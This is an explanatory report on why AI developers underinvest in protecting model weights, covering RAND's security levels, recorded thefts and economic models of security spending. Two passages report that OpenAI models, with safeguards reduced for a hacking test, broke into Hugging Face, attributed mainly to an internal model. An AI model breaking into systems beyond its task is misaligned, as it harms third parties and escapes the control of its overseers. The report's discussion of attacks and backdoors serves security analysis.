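# Why American and Chinese AI developers spend what they do on protecting model weights, and how open releases and fast followers weaken the incentive

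## What model weights are and what it takes to protect them

Model weights are the numbers that training sets inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, called its architecture, and a very long list of weights that those operations use. The weights start as more or less random values. Training runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the model's predictions a little better. The developer ends up with a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough computer chips can run the model.

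Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders or insiders from copying a model's weights without permission. These measures cost money and slow people down, so how much a company invests in them depends on what it expects to lose if someone steals the weights. That loss is smaller if a rival will match the model within months anyway, and smaller still if the company gives the weights away. It also excludes any harm the thief does to others.

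Not all companies keep their model weights private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through its service, by sending requests and receiving answers. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work this way. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), excludes open-weight models on the ground that guarding a particular copy has no value once the model is public.

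### The file, and what a thief can do with it

A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, and about two terabytes at two bytes each. RAND estimated that the frontier models of 2024 (those at or near the highest capability at the time) were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. A security team has more chance to notice a copy sent over a network, because moving a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

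The file is valuable because a thief who copies it gets the model without paying to develop it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture is a far smaller piece of information, and the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. To run a one-terabyte model at a useful speed, the chips must together hold about a terabyte in fast memory, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has slightly more than that. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A small group can therefore use a stolen model for its own purposes, but a company that wants to take the victim's customers still needs data centres full of chips.

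The thief also escapes supervision. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and shut down an account, but it can't do either with a stolen copy on someone else's machine.

### Weights, insights, outputs and integrity

A stolen model becomes outdated because its holder can run it and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), but the file doesn't explain how to build a better one. That takes techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic insights. These insights are very valuable. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

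Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stealing weights with stealing a research insight. Someone who steals weights has a working model immediately, without further research. An insight must first be built into a model, but a developer with chips, data and engineers can apply it to one generation of models after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. Someone who had stolen that method before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later model of their own far more usable.

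Insights are also harder to guard, because many are small. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Locking servers and monitoring network traffic don't prevent such leaks. The main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it, which hinders research. The two assets also overlap, since someone who studies stolen weights can recover some of the techniques behind them.

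A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose capability through distillation, in which a rival puts large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Closed developers sell those answers, so the rival needs only ordinary accounts and never has to steal the weights. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND counts distillation among the ways of attacking a model, and one of its countermeasures is to limit the number of queries from a single set of credentials.

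Integrity means that the weights are still the ones the developer trained. An intruder who can write to the file may choose to alter it instead of stealing it. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the example of a factory, where someone could disrupt production by manipulating a model's weights. RAND's scale does not measure protection against this kind of sabotage. Its 2024 report covers only theft, copying and mimicry, though some of the same access controls would also help against sabotage.

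### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5. The paper draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. It lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. For each class, the paper proposes a set of measures that would probably stop those attackers.

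*Securing AI Model Weights* defines attackers by the people, time and budget they have for a single operation. The security levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also taken every measure in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
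| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but legitimate access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; an insider-threat programme |
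| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

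SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a developer at SL2, which defends only against outsiders. SL4 covers fairly routine espionage, since the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations of that size a year. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

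Part of the rising cost comes from redundancy. A state agency may hold a stock of zero-days, software flaws unknown to their maker, and can use one to get through a layer of defence even if the defender has made no mistake. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Confidential computing, the SL4 measure in the table, uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the rest of the machine while a processor works on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

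RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not disturb legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. A rough calculation helps explain the disagreement. Suppose the hardware lets no more than one megabyte per second out of the machines that hold a one-terabyte model. A thief would need more than eleven days to copy the file, compared with about two hours over an uncapped gigabit line. A single user would never notice the cap, because a thousand words of English take up only about six kilobytes. But ten thousand people who each receive 200 bytes of text a second already use two megabytes per second, twice what the cap allows.

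The experts disagreed more about the upper levels. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and many thought that plenty of organisations already had much of it in place. They differed over the details of SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about whether the measures would work at all. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder the strongest states. They argued most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A developer's claim to have reached SL2 is therefore fairly easy to interpret. If a developer claims SL4, readers can tell which attacker it has in mind, but there is much more room for doubt about whether that attacker would fail.

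RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". A closed model has to be online to earn money, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It wanted new equipment modelled on the sealed devices that banks and others use to hold encryption keys, which can use a secret without releasing it. It also expected that developers would need help from the national security agencies. Work on this has begun, but two publications on SL5 still treat it as a future goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is preparing a standard for SL5, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to achieve it.

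RAND has extended the scale since 2024 but has not replaced it. A revision in June 2024 corrected formatting and added some material to an appendix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the original definitions of attackers and levels and add a parallel scale for algorithmic insights. They call the insight levels ISL1 to ISL5 and relabel the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. They suggest that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks its weights are the more likely target. The plain label SL is still common and refers to weights.

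### The public record of theft

In 2024 RAND knew of one leak, or two on a looser count, of a model that was among the leading ones at the time and that could not be undone. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both models seem to have been leaked by someone who had the file with the developer's permission. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

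The nearest thing to a confirmed case since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of those accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, they came in through an outside cloud provider and ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news account, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached. It is unclear whether they took a usable copy. Fireworks is also not a frontier developer, and the unfinished models belonged to its customers.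 As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that anyone has stolen a frontier developer's weights.

The Fireworks intruders were probably not after weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators attributed the first break-in to a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a day in some cases. A gang without its own chips can make money more easily from a login to a model that someone else is running than from a terabyte of weights.

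In July 2026, OpenAI said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for the solution to an internal test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The incident matters for the RAND scale because the scale sorts attackers by headcount, time and budget. These are a poorer guide to what an attacker can do when software can move through a company's network on its own.

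Theft of know-how is better documented. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period, he was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was founding another.

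It is hard to know how much the lack of confirmed thefts from frontier developers proves. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so, as SecurityWeek points out, the owner may never find out. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record is therefore better evidence about thieves who would reveal themselves by publishing or selling a model than about a state agency that would use it quietly.

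## How a developer weighs the cost of security against the loss from theft

The argument that developers spend too little on weight security has four premises.

1. A developer spends on weight security only up to the private loss that the spending avoids.
2. Publishing a model's weights removes most of that loss.
3. Fast followers, companies that match the leaders' capabilities some months later and at lower cost, shrink it.
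4. Restricting employees' access to the weights makes security more expensive, because it slows research.

The conclusion is that developers spend less on weight security than the public interest calls for.

The private loss is the harm a theft does to the developer, and the public loss is the harm it does to everyone else. A developer that counts only its private loss will underspend on security even if no rival can catch up and tight access rules cost nothing. Publication, fast followers and the cost of restricting staff affect the size of the shortfall. The conclusion applies mainly to closed models.

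### A formula and a worked example

A developer's lead is the number of months before a rival matches its best model. While the lead lasts, the developer can charge more and win the customers who want the best model available. A theft can end the lead early. A security programme pays for the developer if:

**fall in the chance of theft × (monthly profit from the lead × months of lead lost) > direct cost + cost of slower research**

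The following example uses invented figures. A developer's lead earns it $200 million a month and lasts 12 months, so a theft that wipes out the lead costs $2.4 billion. A security programme cuts the chance of theft from 20% a year to 5%, which reduces the expected annual loss by 15% of $2.4 billion, or $360 million. The programme costs $50 million a year in staff and equipment. It also slows research by 5%, which sets the developer back 0.6 months over a year and costs another $120 million. After subtracting the total cost of $170 million, the developer's expected net gain is $190 million a year.

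Most of the cost in this example comes from the slowdown. If the programme slowed research by 13% instead of 5%, it would no longer be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls this view reasonable but thinks that protection is sometimes worthwhile, and that weights are a good thing to focus on.

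Suppose that a theft would also cost the public $10 billion. The same programme saves the public 15% of that, or $1.5 billion, on top of the developer's $360 million. The developer receives none of the $1.5 billion, but this does no harm because it would buy the programme anyway. The problem arises with a second programme, which would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1% at a total cost of $200 million.

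| Programme (invented) | Yearly chance of theft | Total cost | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% to 5% | $170 million | $360 million | $1.5 billion |
| Second | 5% to 1% | $200 million | $96 million | $400 million |

The second programme is worth $496 million in all, well over twice its cost, but a developer that counts only its own $96 million of that benefit will turn it down.

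The private loss depends heavily on who steals the model. A foreign intelligence service that uses it for its own hacking may take no customers from the developer, so the developer could lose almost none of its lead. If the service passes the weights to companies in its own country that have enough chips to serve the model, the developer could lose most of its lead. The public loss follows a different pattern and could be largest when the thief has no interest in the market.

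The $10 billion is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure for the public loss, but the loss could be large. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a stolen frontier model could accelerate cyberattacks or help to cause new pandemics. It reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The developer's safeguards would not help much once the weights were stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen closed weights carry risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. Jeffrey Ladish, head of the non-profit Palisade Research, said in a 2024 talk that Palisade had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

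### The Gordon–Loeb model and the 37% rule

The formula shows whether one programme is worth buying, but not how much to spend when a company can always buy a little more security. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published the standard model for deciding how much to spend.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets out the model. A company has some information to protect. Without further spending, a breach has probability *v* and would cost *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability to *S(z, v)*. The company's net benefit is therefore:

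**(v − S(z, v)) × L − z**

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that no amount of money brings it to zero. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by a dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of a breach, they found that the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

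A simple case shows where the 1/e figure comes from. Suppose every extra million dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that *S = v × e^(−kz)*, where *k* measures how well the spending works. One of the two families has this shape. The best spend is then *ln(kvL)/k*. As a share of the expected loss, *vL*, that is *ln(x)/x*, with *x = kvL*. This share peaks at 1/e, when *x* = e. The company spends the largest share when security measures work moderately well, because very effective measures require little money and ineffective ones are not worth buying.

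In the running example, the developer's expected loss is 20% of $2.4 billion, or $480 million a year, so the rule caps its spending at about $177 million, including the cost of slower research. If further spending removes risk at the same rate as the first programme, the developer's best spend is about $167 million, which leaves a 5% chance of theft. Including the public loss makes the total loss more than five times as large, but the best spend only slightly more than doubles, to about $369 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 1%. Spending rises less than the loss because each halving of the risk costs the same but removes fewer percentage points than the last. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version of the model that adds losses to other organisations and individuals in this way.

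The model also implies that the most exposed company should not always spend the most. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that a company may do better to spend more on information with medium vulnerability than on information with high vulnerability, if spending does little to protect the latter. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that information that is already well protected may not justify any further spending.

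The 37% rule has known exceptions. Mathematicians have proved it for every *S* that is log-convex in *z*, which roughly means that the percentage of remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never rises. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* starts from threats that enough money can remove completely, and constructs curves that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but for which the best spend is almost 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best spend can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Earlier counterexamples by Kjell Hausken used S-shaped curves, on which the first dollars achieve little and later ones much more.

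These exceptions matter at the upper end of RAND's scale. An isolated network with one forgotten connection to the internet may be little safer than an ordinary one, so spending half as much could provide much less than half the protection. The rule is more plausible at SL1 and SL2, where a developer can add inexpensive measures one at a time.

Another limitation of the original model is that it is static and treats the threat as constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts. But the attacks still arrive independently of the company's defences, whereas a thief can look at those defences before deciding what to do.

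### When the thief responds to the defence

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. Its model simplifies one of weapons deployment that dates from work at RAND around 1951. The defender moves first and sets the chance, *s*, that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees *s* and chooses how many attempts to make, each costing *c*, with a success worth *G*. When *G* is much larger than *c*, even one attempt isn't worth its cost if *s* is below about *c/G*. A defender who lowers *s* to that level faces no attack, and Ebel and Mitra call the cost of doing so the price of deterrence.

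A defender who spends too little to deter an attacker completely may attract more attempts, because the attacker needs more tries to win a prize that is still worth having. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the attacker's best effort is about 1.9 attempts. If the defender cuts that chance to 24%, the best effort rises to 3.7 attempts. By their formulas, the overall chance of a breach then falls from 93% to 63%, so the partial defence helps, but far less than the drop in the chance per attempt suggests. The attacker gives up only when the chance per attempt falls below about 10%.

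RAND's budgets for different attackers give a rough idea of what deterrence would require. If a criminal group can mount a $1 million operation and sell the stolen model for $10 million, the developer must keep the chance of success per operation below about 10% to deter it. If a leading state can mount a $10 million operation and values the model at $2.4 billion, as the developer does, that chance must stay below about 0.4%. The sale price and the state's valuation are invented, but the result would be similar whenever the model is worth far more to the state than to the criminals. Deterrence by cost alone may work against criminals, but it is very hard to achieve against a state that badly wants the model.

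Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best choice is always to pay for full deterrence, spend a smaller amount, or spend nothing. The best choice can change abruptly. In one numerical example, the defender should pay for full deterrence if an attempt on the unimproved system would succeed less than about 80% of the time, and spend nothing if the figure is higher. Deterrence can also cost far more than 37% of the expected loss, and in some cases close to the whole potential loss. A developer with weak security and a powerful enemy could therefore rationally conclude that it isn't worth trying to keep that enemy out.

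*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) reaches a related result for attacks on AI systems in general. In the model, the defender can pay to find weaknesses before an attacker does, or to repair the damage faster after a break-in. The attacker gives up once the defender's rate of finding weaknesses multiplied by its rate of repair passes a threshold. That threshold rises with the value of the target and falls with the attacker's cost of searching for a weakness. For a given speed of repair, full deterrence is the defender's best choice only if the cost of finding weaknesses is low enough. The highest cost at which this holds rises with the defender's loss and falls with the attacker's gain. Above that cost, the defender buys some protection, or none, and accepts the remaining risk.

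A state may value a stolen model far more than the developer would lose from its theft. In that case, the developer tends to spend less on security than it would take to deter the theft. If the developer's loss included the harm to the public, deterrence would be its best choice in more cases.

Majumdar and Chavan's results on repair are less useful for weight theft. In their model, harm builds up for as long as a break-in lasts. In one of their numerical experiments, which used illustrative parameters, extra investment in repair left the chance of compromise at 58% but cut the expected time under compromise by more than half. A developer whose weights have already been copied, however, gains little from repair. Fast repair helps only while the thief is still copying, so it is worth more when combined with an output limit that slows the copying.

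*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) complicates the conclusion that developers spend too little on security. In Bono's model, attackers adapt their investment to the defences they find, which reduces the value of each unit of defence. Going beyond the formal model, Bono argues that an attacker with several possible victims picks the one with the best combination of value and weakness, so some of a company's security spending only diverts the attacker to another company. Companies may therefore spend more on private defences than is best for society, and share too little threat intelligence. But Bono adds that a state with a lot to gain will usually stay with its target and switch to simpler methods.

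The objection is partly right for frontier developers, because several have models of similar ability. If better security at one company sends a thief to a comparable rival, the public is no safer. The first company may not gain much either, since whoever holds the rival's stolen model can compete with both. But this affects where the money should go more than how much should be spent in total. The public would gain most from better security at the least secure frontier developer and from defences that protect several companies at once. No single developer has a strong reason to pay for either.

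### Whether developers really decide this way

All these models assume that a company knows its odds and wants to maximise its profit. Some evidence exists on how closely real companies fit that description, though most of it comes from outside AI. For *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed and surveyed executives for the US Department of Homeland Security and studied major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. The executives they interviewed mostly expressed the risk of a breach as an expected loss and gave little or no consideration to harm outside the company. Both findings support the premise that companies spend on security only to avoid their own losses.

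The executives were much less able to put numbers into the formula. All the firms had trouble estimating future losses from breaches, and finance chiefs were less confident than technology chiefs that anyone could do it. Firms tended to wait for a major breach, then raise their security spending immediately and substantially. Waiting can be sensible when a company doesn't yet know how large a threat is, provided it finds out when a breach happens.

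A developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights, but even an unnoticed theft shortens its lead. Its managers see a rival catch up sooner than expected and may credit the rival's talent, so they don't raise their estimate of the risk of theft.

The decision can depend on the estimated chance of theft. Suppose the managers in the running example believe that the yearly chance is 5% when it is really 20%. They correctly expect the first programme to remove three quarters of the risk, but they value that reduction at only $90 million. They therefore turn down a programme that would have left the company $190 million better off.

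Delay has a similar effect. Ladish cites a RAND suggestion that the research needed for the highest level of security could take up to five years. If the $360 million benefit arrived five years after the company paid for it, managers who discount at 20% a year would value it at about $145 million today, less than the $170 million cost.

Gordon and colleagues found that a major breach often hurts a company's earnings for the year and leads to changes among its senior executives, but usually has no significant long-term effect on measures such as its share price. Executives thus have a personal reason to prevent a breach that makes the news, but that reason does not extend to a theft nobody notices.

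A developer would benefit more from good security if customers rewarded it, but customers can't easily see what the developer spends. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical paper from the Bank of Canada, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients from attack. In the model, firms invest too little because clients can't observe the spending, even though firms may try to signal their security to attract business.

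These pressures all push spending below the level that profit alone would justify, but the founders' values may raise it. Several leading developers say their mission is to make AI safe or to benefit humanity, and their founders may want to prevent a catastrophe or protect their country's interests even when doing so is unprofitable. In the running example, modest concern for the public would be enough to justify the second programme, which costs $200 million and saves the developer $96 million and the public $400 million. A founder would approve it if they counted each dollar of public loss as more than 26 cents of company loss.

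Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, accepts that companies have both commercial and moral reasons to protect their weights. He thinks these reasons may be enough to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 for some companies, but are very unlikely to be enough for SL5. He guesses that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he doesn't claim much precision. If the 37% rule held at that level, spending that much would make commercial sense only for a company whose expected yearly loss from theft came to about nine tenths of its budget.

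Competition limits how far founders can act on such concern. A founder who approves the second programme leaves the company $104 million a year worse off than a rival that goes without it. Ladish calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which the companies that take security most seriously fall behind those that don't. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, expects companies to abandon their current plans for strong security because of the cost, and notes that all of their safety policies explicitly allow this.

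## What a developer still has to protect when it publishes its weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Premise 2, that publication removes most of the private loss from theft, relies on this direct effect. Open release also has a substitution effect on other companies, because a thief who can download one good model has less to gain from stealing a similar one from them.

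### The direct effect

In the running example, a $170 million security programme was worth $360 million to a developer with a 12-month lead. If the developer instead publishes each model two months after finishing it, a theft can cost it at most two months of lead, at $200 million a month. Cutting the chance of theft by 15 percentage points is then worth only $60 million, which is $110 million less than the programme costs.

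Even $60 million is a high estimate, because it assumes that theft is as likely in two months as in twelve. If the chance of theft falls in proportion to the time available, the benefit is about $10 million.

If further spending removes risk at the same rate as before, the developer does best to spend nothing, because the first dollar would avert only about 65 cents of expected loss. Some spending becomes worthwhile once the weights stay secret for a little over three months, and the whole programme breaks even at about 5.7 months. If the developer could get the same protection without slowing research, the cost would fall to $50 million and the programme would avert slightly more expected loss than it cost. A company that publishes its models therefore has some reason to buy cheap security that doesn't slow research, but little reason to restrict its researchers.

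Publishing a model also reduces the harm that theft does to the public, but only because everyone gets the model anyway. Someone who steals the weights two months before release gets two extra months to misuse them. Any harm they do after that results from the release, and better security at the developer would not prevent it. Spending little to protect a model that is about to be published is therefore not much of a market failure, even if publishing it is a mistake.

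### The substitution effect

Open releases also reduce what a thief would gain from stealing a rival's closed model. If a state values a closed model at $2.4 billion, and a published model would give it nine tenths of that value for free, stealing the closed model is worth only $240 million. By Ebel and Mitra's rule, the developer could then deter a $10 million operation by keeping the operation's chance of success below about 4%, instead of 0.4%. The developer therefore has less reason to spend on security, but also needs less of it to deter the theft.

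The US government wrote this effect into a regulation in January 2025, when it introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted closed models that were less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The rule measured power by the number of operations used in training, which is a rough proxy because two models with the same number can differ widely in ability. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

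The effect is strongest for older models. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models to be about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A thief interested in hacking would therefore gain little from stealing a year-old closed model.

The newest closed models are harder to replace. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Business customers still kept paying premium prices for Anthropic's closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). As long as customers pay extra for the best model, its developer could lose that revenue if the weights were stolen.

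### What remains worth guarding

Developers keep every model secret for a while before publishing its weights. Commey compares the dates of five releases. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 but took 264 days to publish its largest version. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss could all be downloaded the day they were announced. The period of secrecy is longer than these gaps because it begins when the developer has a working model. If it were only eleven days, the security programme in the running example would be worth about $11 million.

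A developer may also have stronger models that it does not release. OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face identified an internal research model, IM1, as the main driver of the attack. A thief would have good reason to want a model with that ability, even though gpt-oss is freely available.

Open-weight developers usually keep their training data private. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), they also keep their training methods private, though in practice some disclose part of them. Moonshot, for example, released K3 with a detailed technical report and three of its tools for training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Such a report can save rivals a lot of work, but it doesn't give them the training data or the staff's experience.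 A company that publishes one model after another depends heavily on that experience.

Many open-weight developers also run their models for customers and so hold those customers' data. A breach of that data would harm the developer and its customers whether or not the weights were public. Meta's prices give a rough idea of what such data is worth. Meta sells its closed model Muse Spark 1.2 at a steep discount to customers who let it train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists the discounted price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, compared with standard rates of $1.25 and $4.25. A customer who sends ten million tokens and receives one million would pay $1.20 instead of $16.75. The discount doesn't reflect only the value of the data, since Meta may also want to attract new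 customers and limits how fast they can use the discounted service.

Finally, the developer has to protect the integrity of the published file. If an intruder planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) before release, it could spread to a great many users before anyone noticed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has no reliable way to recall those copies. The paper also notes that after release, open-weight models often pass through many parties, any of which could introduce harmful behaviour.

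Integrity is easier to protect than secrecy in one respect, because a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights file that lets anyone check that their downloaded copy matches the original. The fingerprint is no help if someone altered the weights before the developer computed it, so the developer still has to control who can write to the file.

### Companies that publish some of their models

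OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models and publish weaker ones. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one to run in 16 gigabytes. Google similarly keeps Gemini closed and publishes Gemma. Premise 2 holds for gpt-oss and Gemma, but it has almost no bearing on how well these companies should guard their best models, which account for most of the potential loss.

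Moonshot is a better test, because it published its best model. Moonshot describes K3 as its most powerful open-source coding model, as quoted in a July article in Fortune (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Once Moonshot had published the weights, it had no reason to keep them secret.

After publication, Moonshot still earns money from K3 through contracts and its own service, neither of which depends on keeping the weights secret. The licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerator chips, which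 means many users will pay someone else to run it.

Meta has changed its policy twice in 2026. After years of publishing its Llama models, it released Muse Spark in April, its first model without open weights, The Decoder reported. On 10 August, it published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion weights. It also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within weeks, but it is unclear whether they did. By late August, Meta's own list of models already included *Muse Spark 1.3*, so even if Meta kept its promise, the open version would not have been its newest.

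Releasing Glimmer's weights gives Meta no reason to protect Muse Spark less. Meta trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Anyone who stole Muse Spark would get a stronger model than Glimmer and could use it to train small models of their own.

Meta's policy changes also show why a developer might protect a model that it expects to publish. A theft would take away the choice to keep the model closed. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks it is equally likely to publish after two months or to keep the model closed for the full 12. On average, it has seven months of lead at stake, so the programme is worth $210 million and pays for itself. It breaks even if the chance of staying closed is a little over one third. A company may also need years to build strong security,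 so it can't wait until it has decided to close its models.

The size of a developer's lead influences whether it publishes its weights. An August article in Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in that position gives up less by publishing than the leader would, and it also loses less if its weights are stolen. A small lead may therefore contribute to both openness and weak security, which would explain part of the link between them.

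### A model of whom secrecy delays

Commey analyses release policy from society's point of view. In the model, a developer already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep it closed, give selected defenders early access before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions. If the system stays closed, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute, and each group finds one after a random delay.

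The attackers have several routes to a substitute, including theft, distillation, a rival's open release and their own research. Commey assumes that the routes are independent and that each has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment. The rates then add up:

**average wait in years = 1 ÷ (yearly rate of theft + yearly rate of all other routes)**

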